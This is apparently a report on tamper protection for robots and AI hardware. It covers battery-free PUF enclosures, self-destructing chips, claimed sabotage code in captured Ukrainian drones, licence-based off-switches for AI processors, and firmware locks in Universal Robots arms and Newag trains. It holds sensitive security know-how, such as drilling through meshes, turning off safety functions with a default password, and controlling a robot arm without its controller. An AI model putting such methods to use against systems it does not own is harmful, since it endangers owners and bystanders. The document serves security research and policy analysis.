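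Encrypting the PIN on its way to the card would have helped, though the researchers did not consider it foolproof. They reported the flaws in November 2007, and Ingenico did not reply to their later questions, according to the University of Cambridge.

The researchers also blame the certification system. Shops bought terminals from a list approved by the banks, but customers could lose money if the protection failed. Robots can raise a similar problem, because the maker and the owner choose the protection but a passer-by may be hurt if it fails.

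### Enclosures without a battery

A battery-powered alarm has to work from manufacture until disposal. HP's Atalla module has ten batteries for this purpose. Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that batteries add weight, make devices less robust and complicate storage and shipping. Because the alarm circuit has to save power for years, it also cannot measure the enclosure very sensitively.

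Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery because the cover itself supplies the key. It is a physically unclonable function large enough to protect a circuit board, made with standard flexible-circuit technology. Electrodes cross inside the cover, and tiny manufacturing differences affect how much charge each crossing can hold. A circuit underneath measures 128 differences between these capacitances and sorts each into one of about 40 intervals. By a cautious estimate, each measurement contributes 3.46 secret bits, for a total of about 443.

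As in the SRAM version, the device corrects errors in its measurements and derives its key from them at each start, so it holds no key to erase when the power is off. If someone has drilled through the cover, the measurements change and the device derives the wrong key. The device also runs separate checks for damage while it is on.

The team made 115 covers and drilled holes in several of them, sometimes repairing the broken electrodes with fine wire.

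| Hole | Measurements destroyed | Secret bits lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm, no repair | At least 23 | About 80 |
| 5 mm, repaired | 18 | About 62 |
| 0.3 mm, repaired | 8 | About 28 |

An attacker who could measure everything else would still have to guess the lost bits. Guessing 80 bits is impractical, but 28 bits have only about 270 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. A second kind of measurement would still have detected all three holes. The researchers also doubt that an attacker could do much through a single 0.3 mm hole. For the 5 mm hole, they made the attack easier by reconnecting some electrodes before mounting the cover.

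Temperature also changes the measurements. Immler and colleagues tested covers from −20 to 60 °C. In a representative group of measurements, the drift remaining after correction was below 130 units, well within an interval of about 500. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, analysed data from the same type of cover with a different correction and found that most measurements moved by up to 700 units, and some by as much as 1,500 at 60 °C.

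Error correction can compensate for such changes, but it can also compensate for damage from a drill. Garb and colleagues designed a code meant to correct the changes but not the drill damage, and achieved 100-bit security from a 306-bit secret. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated that 128-bit security needs at least 459 measuring cells in a practical scenario, and showed that 1,400 would be enough. The cover that Immler and colleagues tested has 128 cells, so a product at that security level would need a much finer or larger mesh, or a different way of measuring it.

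*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposes replacing the mesh with a few antennas that monitor a whole metal case, since an object pushed into the case changes how radio waves travel inside it. This version protected an entire server. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a programmable reflector to make detection more sensitive and robust. In a robot's torso, moving cables and joints would constantly change the radio signals, so the method would probably suit only a rigid box inside the torso.

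### What changes in a robot

None of the devices described so far is a robot, and temperature would be the first problem for a robot maker who copied IBM's design. A delivery robot with the 4770's thresholds would stop working whenever its computer fell below freezing. A robot left in a closed van in summer could exceed the card's 60 °C storage limit, although the keys should survive until about 90 °C. The maker could set wider limits, but would have to check that the memory still loses its contents quickly at the lowest permitted temperature.

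The battery is a problem for robots that spend years in storage. An alarm circuit that draws 5 microamps would drain a 220 milliamp-hour coin cell in 44,000 hours, or about five years. A robot with a working life of 15 years would need two replacements, and someone would have to keep the circuit powered during each one. If the owner forgot to replace the cell, the circuit would erase the robot's keys, just as it would during an attack. The robot's main battery could power the circuit most of the time, but owners remove it for shipping and repair.

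Movement may also cause false alarms. According to Immler and colleagues, battery-powered enclosures are more likely to raise them in transit, when temperature and vibration can exceed normal operating conditions. A walking robot shakes its electronics in normal use and sometimes falls over. The researchers tested the battery-free covers against heat, humidity and ageing, but not against such movement, and the parts they had not fixed in place gave unreliable measurements. The material is also meant to bend only once, during assembly, so it could not cover a moving joint.

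Sealing a powerful computer makes it harder to cool. Dyer and colleagues found that the 4758's packaging trapped heat and limited how fast its components could run. The 4770 uses at most about 23 watts and needs a steady flow of air over its casing, while NVIDIA's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots, can use up to 130 watts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies the same problem in AI data centres, where cooling and fast data connections have to pass through the enclosure. It also notes little evidence of tamper-proofing succeeding in practice.

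A humanoid has computers throughout its body. If the maker seals only the main one, an attacker can connect to the cables that carry its commands to the joints, much as Drimer and colleagues tapped the wire beside a protected processor. Sealing every joint controller would require dozens of small enclosures, each with its own battery or measuring circuit. It would be cheaper to put a key in each controller's chip and have the joints reject commands without a valid cryptographic code. An attacker could still open a joint and attack its chip, but would gain control of only that joint if every controller had a different key.

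Repairs would also become more expensive. Immler and colleagues designed their sealed unit so that even its owner cannot service it, so a failed fan or memory chip inside could require a new computer. IBM's data sheet gives no price for the 4770. For AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guess that buyers would normally tolerate a 1–2% cost increase. On a $20,000 robot, that would leave $200 to $400 for the enclosure, its sensors and the extra assembly work. Judging by the cheap payment terminals, a switch and a simple mesh could fit within this budget but may provide little protection.

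### When an erased key stops a robot

Erasing a key prevents reflashing only if the robot needs that key to run. A 4758 damaged in an attack might still run the same software, as Dyer and colleagues point out, but it could no longer prove its identity or read its encrypted data. A 4770 cannot finish starting after its secrets are erased, because its boot software needs them.

| Purpose of the erased key | What an attacker can still do |
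|---|---|
| Proving the robot's identity | Run the robot outside its fleet |
| Decrypting the disk | Install a new system, if the robot accepts one |
| Decrypting all start-up firmware | Replace the main computer |
| Authorising commands to the joints | Replace the joint controllers too |

Erasing the disk key would keep a thief from reading the owner's data and the maker's programs, but it would not stop the thief from replacing them.

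Secure boot might still block the thief's firmware, because the tamper response does not erase the public key used to verify firmware. If the thief has already defeated secure boot, perhaps with a voltage fault, erasing the disk key does not restore that check.

The maker could instead use a chip that accepts only encrypted firmware and keeps the decryption key in erasable memory. Once the key was erased, the chip could not start any firmware, the maker's or the thief's. A Jetson keeps its keys in permanent fuses, so the maker would need a different chip or an additional one. The thief could still replace the disabled computer with another and connect it to the motors.

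To prevent this, the joint controllers would have to verify that each command came from the original computer. Once that computer had erased its key, the joints would not move under a replacement, so the thief would have to replace or break into every joint controller. The parts would still have some resale value.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish attackers who want to avoid detection from those who don't care. Tamper evidence can deter a dishonest technician who expects an inspection. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) proposes shape-memory materials that would leave a permanent mark without power, which could suit a robot in long storage. A thief has no reason to worry about such a mark, so only a response that disables the machine helps against theft.

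Erasing the keys would also disable an honest owner's robot after a flat battery or a hard fall. The owner would need someone to install a new key and pair it with every joint. If only the maker could do this, the owner could not restore the robot once the maker closed down or stopped supporting the model. If any workshop could do it, a thief could use the same service unless the workshop first checked who owned the robot.

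## Self-destructing chips: from the laboratory to drones and AI processors

IBM's card erases its keys but leaves its circuits intact. A chip can instead physically damage itself, so that nobody can restore it by loading new keys or firmware. Engineers have demonstrated this in test chips, and some researchers in AI policy want it in data-centre processors. Russian drone operators say that captured Ukrainian drones sabotage attempts to reuse them, but there is little evidence for this. In civilian robots, physical destruction would probably ruin more machines belonging to honest owners than to attackers.

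### A circuit that wears out its own key

In February 2024 Eric Hunt-Schroeder presented a self-destructing circuit at a chip-design conference in San Francisco. Hunt-Schroeder was a manager at the chip company Marvell and a doctoral student of Tian Xia at the University of Vermont. The circuit is a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from small manufacturing differences. Other researchers had reportedly used an electron microscope to clone PUFs made from ordinary memory cells, and Hunt-Schroeder wanted a key that could be permanently destroyed.

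Moore (2024), in *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes*, explains that the circuit applies 2.5 volts to the lines leading to its key-generating cells. The transistors work at less than 1 volt, so the higher voltage greatly speeds up two kinds of wear.

**Electromigration** breaks connections. The higher voltage drives more current through very narrow metal lines, and the moving electrons push metal atoms out of place until a gap opens. By Black's equation, the usual formula, a line's expected life falls with roughly the square of the current density, so ten times the current cuts its life to about a hundredth. The extra heat shortens it further.

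**Dielectric breakdown** creates unwanted connections. Each transistor has a thin insulating layer that lets it switch on and off. Excess voltage makes this layer fail, so current flows straight through it and the transistor stops working. Once enough cells have failed in either way, the chip can no longer derive its old key.

The published measurements include how reliably the key can be read before it is destroyed. *3nm Physical Unclonable Function with Multi-Mode Self-Destruction and 3.48×10⁻⁵ Bit Error Rate* (Hunt-Schroeder, Lin-Butler and colleagues, 2024) reports about one wrong bit in 28,700, far fewer than memory cells with a 15% error rate. Without error correction, a chip reading a 128-bit key at that rate would get at least one bit wrong about once in 225 starts.

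Moore does not say how long the destruction takes or how many cells survive it. The time matters because an attacker might cut the power halfway through. IBM's card overwrites its keys in less than a millisecond and has a backup battery. The Vermont circuit also needs power to damage itself, so a maker would have to add a battery or a charged capacitor. Otherwise an attacker could disconnect the chip first and then study it.

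The circuit also needs a trigger. The inventors told the Vermont newspaper Seven Days in autumn 2024 that this could be damage to a metal case around the chip, or a code that the owner enters before recycling the device. They also suggested using the circuit in military equipment whose data should exist only until a mission ends.

Hunt-Schroeder and Xia (2023) described an earlier version of the circuit in *12-nm Stable Pre-Amplifier Physical Unclonable Function With Self-Destruct Capability*, and the group has since measured test chips from three generations of manufacturing technology. By autumn 2024, the inventors had applied for a patent but did not know how or when they would bring the circuit to market. Nobody appears to have announced a product with it since.

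In 2015 engineers at PARC, Xerox's research centre in California, demonstrated a chip that shattered on command. They built it on glass with strong internal stresses, similar to toughened window glass. A laser beam switched on a small heater, the heat cracked the glass, and the stresses broke the rest into fragments. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work because it wanted electronics that soldiers could leave behind without an enemy recovering them.

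### A key, a processor or a whole machine

News reports call all of these chips self-destructing, but the damage varies widely. Hunt-Schroeder told Seven Days that nobody would see a cloud of smoke. The Vermont circuit ruins the part that produces the key, and the rest of the processor may still work.

| What is destroyed | Method | Stage of development | What a thief can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
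| Key | Raised voltage in a PUF | Test chips | The processor, if it can start without the key |
| Processor | Voltage surge, blown fuses, heat or shattering | Laboratory work and proposals | The rest of the machine, with a new computer |
| Whole machine | Explosives in drones | Russian reports from the war in Ukraine | Scrap and undamaged parts |

After a chip destroys itself, a thief can still fit another computer, just as after a key is erased, unless the robot's joints accept commands only from the original computer. If they do, erasing the key is enough to stop the robot. Physical destruction helps mainly when the attacker might restore the key or wants to study the chip.

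### Captured drones in Ukraine

In spring 2025 several news outlets reported that Ukrainian FPV (first-person view) drones carried malicious code to sabotage anyone who captured and reused them. A pilot steers these small aircraft through an on-board camera. Russian troops recover the ones that jamming has brought down and reprogram them.

One of the earliest accounts was dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses*, from around the end of March. It drew on the Telegram channel of a Russian project that trains drone operators, and on a pro-Ukrainian user of the social network X who follows such channels. The Russian project claimed that the code came in three forms:

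- One burns out the USB port of a computer connected to the drone.
- Another blocks every attempt to reflash the drone.
- The third stays hidden during reflashing. When the drone flies again, it lets the Ukrainians take over the controls or reveals where the operator and the workshop are.

The story then spread without much new evidence. Vikram Mittal, a defence correspondent for Forbes, analysed the tactic. According to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine's Trojan horse drones expose Russian operators after capture*, the evidence was a video on social media and a Reddit post that listed the same three effects. On 10 April, *Ukraine's Trojan Horse Drones* (McNabb, 2025) presented Ukraine's use of the code as fact. Neither dev.ua nor Euromaidan Press cites a sample of the code, an outside analysis or a Ukrainian confirmation.

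The Russian project was warning its own operators about a weakness, so it is less likely that the project made the story up. But technicians may blame a virus when a damaged drone short-circuits a laptop. Ukraine benefits if Russian technicians are afraid to connect captured drones, whether or not the malware exists. Some of the project's advice on protection also makes little sense, at least in dev.ua's translation.

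The claim about reflashing is the easiest to believe. Many microcontrollers have a setting that permanently blocks reprogramming, so a drone maker could prevent reflashing without any malicious code. This would cost the Russians little, because a replacement flight controller usually costs tens of dollars and the motors, frame and camera would still work.

Burning out a USB port is harder. Software cannot normally raise the port's voltage far enough, so someone would have to add a circuit to the drone. Code that survives reflashing would need to be in a chip that the technicians do not overwrite. To report its location, the drone would also have to determine it, and many cheap FPV drones have no satellite receiver.

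The reports are best treated as an unconfirmed but partly plausible Russian claim. If Ukraine has such protection, it probably isn't on every drone. Nykonchuk's *Provocations Involving Ukrainian Drones* reports more recent signs that Russia is reusing captured long-range drones, possibly to stage attacks that look Ukrainian. This suspicion is also uncertain, because it comes from a photograph that an adviser to Ukraine's president published.

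### AI processors that disable themselves

The most detailed proposals for self-destructing processors concern data centres. Governments might one day agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, and each want proof that the others are complying. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider a monitoring processor attached to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The likely attacker is the chip's owner, perhaps with a state's resources.

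*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the same kind of design with a milder default. When someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign reports about its work. Permanently disabling the AI chip is optional.

Petrie and Aarne explain when the option would be necessary. If a government only wants to know what a chip has done, tamper evidence is enough, because inspectors will discover a broken enclosure. If it wants a guarantee about future use, the owner could break the enclosure, remove the monitor and carry on openly. The guarantee then holds only if the chip stops working first. They suggest three ways to disable it:

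- **A voltage surge.** Capacitors charge during normal operation and discharge into the chip when a sensor detects tampering. Makers could add these to existing boards.
- **Antifuses.** These start as open connections, and a high voltage closes them permanently. A designer could spread thousands or millions through a chip that works only while they have the right pattern. This requires a new chip design.
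- **Nanothermite.** A small electrical pulse ignites a layer of reactive particles, and the heat destroys the circuits beneath. Petrie and Aarne call this more experimental.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists further methods from laboratory research, including releasing acid onto the silicon and heating a material that expands and shatters the chip. A less destructive alternative is to delete the calibration values that a chip needs to communicate with other components.

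The researchers who describe these methods have serious doubts about them. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break into the best existing enclosures, though nobody can estimate the cost per device well. They also warn that if disabling a chip relies on encrypted firmware, one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could leak a readable copy, which an attacker could use to revive every captured chip.

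O'Gara and colleagues note that most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices, whereas an AI chip uses hundreds of watts. They want engineers to test existing protections on high-performance chips before anyone relies on them. They also worry about false alarms, which could interrupt work across a cluster of thousands of chips even if each chip rarely raised one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists the use of self-destruct mechanisms as an open research question.

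### An off-switch that destroys nothing

A chip can also refuse to work without permission, which avoids permanent damage. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small security blocks in each AI processor, each controlling some essential part of the calculation. A block works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number.
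2. The owner sends the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into the chip, then raises its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The chip needs no "off" signal to stop working, so a smuggler cannot keep it running by keeping it away from any network. An old licence cannot be reused because the random number has changed. The chip contains no secret to steal, since the public key can only check licences.

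A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. Using so many blocks is meant to defeat the fault attacks that worked on Tesla's computers and the RP2350. If an attacker has a 99% chance of disabling any one block and must disable 1,000 on the same chip, the chance of disabling them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, provided the attempts are independent. But a design flaw would be present in every block, and an attacker who found it could disable them all in the same way. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs with different kinds of cryptography.

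The off-switch can fail in several ways. If someone destroyed every copy of the authoriser's key, all the chips would stop permanently. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licences, and a broken network connection could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the keys in widely separated places, requiring several parties to approve each licence, and issuing licences that last for days. Petrie does not settle who should decide which owners get licences.

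Petrie designed the off-switch for data centres, and it would suit robots less well. The allowance resets to zero whenever the power goes off, so a delivery robot that restarted in a basement without reception could not move until someone supplied it with a licence. If a robot's maker or regulator stopped issuing licences, the robot would be as unusable as if its processor had been destroyed.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

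In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a post that the company's chips should never have kill switches or backdoors. US lawmakers had recently proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to verify their location. A few days before the post, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any.

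Reber argued that attackers would eventually find and use any built-in control, and that a flaw in hardware would be permanent. Reber considered a phone's remote-wipe function different because the phone's owner chooses to use it. The post also cited the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s to give the government access to private phone calls. Researchers found weaknesses in it, and it never came into wide use.

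Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government can switch off, but that does not make it wrong. O'Gara and colleagues had themselves cited the Clipper chip as a warning a few months earlier. They also accept that a monitoring agency with power over AI chips would become a target for attackers, who might use its controls to disrupt legitimate work.

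Supporters of hardware controls reply that the bill mainly required location verification, which does not switch anything off. They add that the published proposals differ from a secret backdoor, because Petrie and Aarne want open designs that outsiders can inspect. O'Gara and colleagues would limit controls to the most powerful data-centre chips and could require several countries to approve any change. They also point to Intel On Demand, a commercial system in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of their processors, so customers have evidently accepted some control by the manufacturer after a sale.

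Openness answers the objection to secrecy, but someone still has to hold the keys. Requiring several parties to agree makes the keys harder to steal, but those parties could also agree to disable chips for political reasons. Firmware signing already gives manufacturers some of this power. Petrie and Aarne think makers could change the firmware of existing AI chips to require regular authorisation. A robot maker that signs its robots' updates could add a similar requirement.

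Reber's argument about remote control applies less to a chip that responds only to its own tamper sensors, because no outsider can send it a command. The owner's main worry is then that a sensor may give a false reading.

### Twenty-eight ruined robots

Nobody appears to have proposed that civilian robots should physically destroy their processors in response to tampering. The Vermont inventors suggested laptops and military equipment, and the AI proposals concern data centres. Research on robot safety tends to have the opposite aim. Feng and colleagues include recoverability in their definition of safety, meaning that a robot can detect a fault, isolate it and compensate for it. They would measure this partly by how often a robot's fallback routines succeed, but a robot whose controller has been destroyed cannot use these routines unless another computer runs them.

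To illustrate the damage false alarms could do, suppose a maker has sold 28,000 robots, about the number on China's identity platform at its launch. Each has a 0.1% chance per year of destroying its processor by mistake. In one year, attackers tamper with five robots, and the sensors catch 90% of attacks.

**False alarms: 28,000 × 0.001 = 28**

**Attacks caught: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5**

**Share of destroyed units that someone had attacked: 4.5 ÷ (28 + 4.5) ≈ 14%**

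About six out of seven destroyed processors would be in robots that nobody had attacked. If a new computer cost $2,000 with labour, replacing the 28 lost to false alarms would cost $56,000 a year, or about $12,400 for each attack caught. Over 15 years, about 1.5% of the robots would suffer a false alarm. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.016% a year, or one in 6,200 robots, before half of the destroyed processors came from attacked robots.

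The result depends mostly on how common attacks are. If an enemy captured and opened 14,000 of 28,000 military drones, the same sensors would catch 12,600 attacks, and the 28 false alarms would be about 0.2% of all alarms. Self-destruction can therefore make sense for a weapon even if it is a poor choice for a warehouse robot with identical electronics.

Adding sensors can increase the number of processors lost to false alarms. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one. If a robot had ten sensors, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the fleet would lose about 279 processors a year instead of 28.

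The maker could instead require two sensors to agree. If each independently detects 90% of attacks, they will both detect 81% of them, and unrelated false alarms will seldom coincide. However, a hard fall or a hot afternoon could set off both.

Temperature caused this kind of trouble in PACTOR, a detector that Moore describes. Researchers at Columbia University and Intel built it to sense when someone touches a probe to the wires between a processor and its memory. The first version raised false alarms when hot and missed real attacks when cold, so the team added a temperature sensor that adjusts the detection threshold.

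### Setting it off on purpose

An attacker may want the chips to self-destruct. A competitor could ruin a warehouse's robots this way, or a criminal could threaten to do so unless the owner paid.

Someone standing next to a robot can already break it with a hammer, so a self-destruct sensor that reacts only to physical intrusion adds little danger. It does make the damage easier to hide, because a short burst of heat might destroy the processor without marking the casing, and the owner might blame a faulty component.

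A destruction command sent through software is much more dangerous. The Vermont inventors imagine owners sending one to a laptop before recycling it. On a robot like the ones Unitree sold in 2025, an intruder with root access might have been able to send the same command from Bluetooth range. If one flaw affected a whole fleet, an attacker could destroy every robot in it within minutes, and no update could repair them.

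The maker can leave out the command and let only sensors trigger destruction. If owners need a command for recycling, a secure element could require the owner's signature and the press of a button inside the case. An attacker would then need physical access to each robot. The main Linux system should not be able to trigger the circuit by itself.

### Stopping before destroying

A data-centre processor can fail at any moment without injuring anyone. If a humanoid's controller fails while the robot is walking, the robot may fall on someone. It could also drop a patient it is lifting or a heavy box it is carrying. Cutting power to the motors is also unsafe for a robot that needs them to stay upright.

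A separate safety controller has to bring the robot to a safe state before the main processor destroys itself. An industrial arm can slow down and apply its brakes, but a humanoid might need to put down its load and then kneel or sit. The safety controller needs its own power, sensors and firmware, or the same fault could disable both the controller and the main processor.

A robot may need several seconds to stop safely, whereas a drill might reach a key much sooner. The maker can resolve this conflict by having the device erase its identity and storage keys at once, because the motors do not need them to stop. The device would destroy the processor only after the safety controller had confirmed that the robot was at rest.

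If the joints accept only authenticated commands, the safety controller needs its own key for them, which it can erase after the robot stops. Otherwise the erasure would freeze the joints mid-step.

A simpler rule would be to allow destruction only while the motors are off. Falls and vibration are most likely to cause false alarms while the robot is walking, when an attacker will rarely try to open the case. The rule would therefore prevent many false alarms and give up little protection. The maker would have to ensure that an attacker could not block destruction by faking a signal that the motors were running.

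### Losing the evidence

Destroying a processor may also destroy the record of what happened to it. After a collision, investigators would want the robot's camera images, commands and software version, but the impact could trigger the tamper sensors and erase them. An operator who feared a lawsuit could even open the case deliberately to erase them. The data that a hacker recovered from a Tesla for a crash trial would have been lost if the car's computer had destroyed its storage.

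A maker could keep the log in a separate, impact-resistant memory that the tamper response does not affect. The robot could encrypt each entry with a public key whose matching private key is stored elsewhere. A thief who took the memory could not read it, and the robot would hold no secret that it needed to erase. Sending a hash of the log to a server every few minutes would make later changes detectable.

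Someone outside the robot would then hold the private key. If the maker held it, an injured person would depend on the maker to provide evidence against itself. A court or an independent investigator might be a better choice, especially for a robot that records the inside of a home.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each AI chip should regularly send a signal that all is well, so that the operator can investigate any chip that stops. Robots in a fleet could do the same, though they lose their network connections far more often than servers do.

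### Milder responses

A robot can react to different alarms in different ways. At the false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the harm to honest owners would depend on the reaction, as follows.

| Response | What an attacker loses | What 28 false alarms a year would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event and warn the owner | The chance to work unnoticed | 28 messages to check |
| Limited mode, such as low speed and no fleet access | Full use of the robot | 28 inspections |
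| Switch to a new key | The use of a copied old key | 28 new registrations |
| Erase the keys | The robot's identity and encrypted data | 28 visits from a technician to install new keys |
| Destroy the processor | The processor and everything in it | 28 new computers |

A loose cover often results from ordinary maintenance, so a warning is enough. Encryption is another mild response. When PACTOR detects a probe, it can make the processor encrypt its memory traffic, so a false alarm only reduces speed somewhat and uses some extra energy.

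Limited mode keeps the robot useful while the owner finds out what happened. A hospital robot could finish moving to a safe place, after which it would not lift anything. The safety controller should enforce the limit, because an attacker who has taken over the main computer could bypass any limit enforced there.

Marvell has developed a way to replace a PUF key without replacing the chip. Its patent *Reconfigurable bitcell for PUF key generation* describes cells whose upper and lower halves the chip can combine in different ways. Four cells give 16 possible pairs, and a new selection of pairs gives a new key. In a 2024 post, Marvell presents the technology as a way for aerospace and defence customers to keep using a chip whose key has been compromised, and so avoid a long procurement process.

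According to the patent, the data for the old key may still physically exist in the chip. Software marks that key as invalid, so the protection depends on the software and on every server that used to accept the key. The Vermont circuit physically removes the old key, but the owner then needs another source of identity.

A robot maker could combine these responses according to how strong the evidence of tampering is and how easily the owner can recover. The robot would log the opening of its cover. If a mesh around the secure element were cut, the robot would erase the keys immediately, since waiting could expose them and an authorised workshop could install new ones. Physical destruction could wait until a person had inspected the robot, because a processor without keys has few secrets left to protect.

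The most reasonable civilian use of a self-destructing chip may be at the end of a robot's life. China's specification already requires wiping a humanoid's data before recycling. An owner who also destroyed the key circuit could be more confident that nobody would revive the robot's old identity. The motors and battery could still go to a repairer if the law and the maker's software allowed their reuse.

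## Universal Robots and Newag: firmware locks, repair and the law

A lock that keeps thieves from changing a machine's firmware usually keeps out its owner and independent repairers too. Researchers who took apart three industrial robots found more than 100 security flaws and a changed plug that stopped owners from combining old and new parts. In Poland, researchers found code in passenger trains that stopped the trains from running after they had been in an independent workshop. The manufacturer, Newag, denies putting the code there and is suing the researchers. EU law will soon require robot makers to protect safety software and record changes to it, but not to use a hardware root of trust. The EU's new repair rules don't cover robots.

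### Three robots taken apart

Mayoral-Vilches, Glera-Picón and colleagues dismantled Universal Robots' UR3 arm, its newer UR3e arm and the MiR-100, a wheeled robot from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). The American company Teradyne owns both makers. Over two years the researchers found more than 100 flaws in the three robots, 17 of which received new entries in the CVE catalogue.

The Universal Robots controller automatically ran certain script files as root without checking them and installed add-on software without an integrity check. The MiR-100 would boot an operating system from an attached drive. Its safety controller, made by SICK, had a default password that let an intruder turn off safety functions. Strict secure boot would have blocked the foreign operating system but would not have prevented an intruder from using the default password.

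Two of the 17 entries describe manufacturers' programs that anyone with access to the controller could copy. Encryption would fix this but would also make it harder for future researchers to look for flaws.

The researchers blocked the password attack themselves by placing an ordinary hardware firewall between the MiR-100's main computer and its safety controller, without changing the firmware. They recommend such additions when a maker does not respond. They say they disclosed all the flaws responsibly, but their paper includes no reply from either maker.

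They also question the safety of the UR3. Its safety logic runs on an NXP microcontroller whose data sheet states that NXP did not design it for safety-critical systems. This is limited evidence of a safety problem, because chip makers often include such disclaimers and a safety assessment considers the whole circuit. The researchers consider the programmable chip in the UR3e a much better choice.

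Most of the researchers worked for Alias Robotics, which sells robot security and published the paper. The paper declares no conflict of interest. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the teardowns, acknowledges funding from a grant to the company. The researchers listed the flaws in a public database, so outsiders can check them, but the paper's claims about the makers' motives need more caution.

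### The changed plug

Those claims concern planned obsolescence, designing a product so that its owner has to replace it sooner than necessary. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that Teradyne's companies supply repair parts only to certified firms. They also found that Universal Robots changed the plug between the controller and the arm when it introduced the UR3e, although the power and data lines still matched.

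The researchers used parts costing less than €20 to build two adapters that let either controller connect to either arm. With such an adapter, a customer whose old controller failed might keep the arm instead of buying a complete new robot.

They could think of no reason for the new plug except obsolescence, but safety is another plausible reason. The UR3e has an additional force sensor and redesigned safety electronics, and an incompatible plug prevents customers from combining parts that nobody has assessed together. The paper shows that such combinations work electrically, but it reports no safety tests of them and cites no evidence of what Universal Robots intended.

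In a second experiment, the researchers removed the UR3e's controller and connected a Raspberry Pi to the tool mount at the end of the arm. They made the arm perform simple movements by replaying recorded commands. They advise against using this setup in production because it has no safety functions.

Such access might help a repairer, but an attacker could use it too. Joints that accepted only authenticated commands would block both, and the €20 adapter would work only if the owner could pair the arm with its new controller.

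### Trains that would not start

In 2017 Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-west Poland. When the trains were due for a major inspection in 2021, the independent workshop Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS) beat Newag and another bidder for the contract. The first trains SPS inspected would not start afterwards.

Contractual fines against SPS for the delays eventually reached 2 million złoty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland. Newag attributed the stoppage to a "safety system", but RailTarget reports that no such system appears in 20,000 pages of documentation.

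SPS hired Sergiusz Bazański, Michał Kowalczyk and Jakub Stępniewicz, members of the security research group Dragon Sector. According to INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer*, they analysed the software for two months before they got the trains running. They later examined trains from other operators and found locks in 24 of 29.

The conditions for locking varied. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* describes an early version of the lock that disabled a train after it stood still for ten days. A later version waited 21 days and also used satellite positioning to check whether the train was near a known workshop. One batch of trains shut down and stranded passengers while passing through the station in Mińsk Mazowiecki, the town where the third bidder for the 2021 inspection has its workshop.

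Newag blamed the first failures on faulty servicing, but two trains still waiting to go to SPS locked up with the same symptoms. Newag got them running again without revealing what it had fixed. When Dragon Sector examined them afterwards, the lock's waiting time had risen from 10 to 21 days. This suggests someone changed the software around the time of Newag's repair, but it does not prove who wrote the lock.

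Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes a train with a calendar-based lock that disables it on 21 November and 21 December each year, until the first day of the following month. An independent workshop was due to service this train in November 2021. Woźniak adds that Poland's national computer emergency team considered Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy.

The researchers unlocked trains by changing stored values, such as settings, rather than the program itself, because a changed program would have needed new certification before the train could carry passengers. They left the train with the calendar lock unrepaired because that lock depended on the date, not on a stored value. Another railway, Koleje Mazowieckie, disconnected the satellite receiver.

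Secure boot would not have helped the railways if the lock was in software that Newag had approved, but signatures could have helped settle who was responsible. A valid Newag signature on the locking code would have been strong evidence against the company, unless someone had stolen its key. The lack of a valid signature would have supported Newag's suggestion that someone else had added the code. However, encrypting the firmware might have kept the researchers from finding the lock.

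### Newag's denial and the court cases

In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), Newag denies ever introducing anything to cause breakdowns or block competitors' repairs. It argues that it had no motive, because maintenance is only about 5% of its business and breakdowns harm its reputation. But 5% of its 2020 revenue would be about 66 million złoty, a substantial sum. According to iFixit, Kowalczyk claims that Newag charged about €25,000 to unlock a train.

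In December 2023 Newag suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. Woźniak reports that Newag later stated in its lawsuit that Dragon Sector had installed no modified software. Dragon Sector had already said the same in a statement quoted by Railway Technology. Newag's own statement makes it hard for the company to argue that Dragon Sector added the locks, though it doesn't rule out that someone else did.

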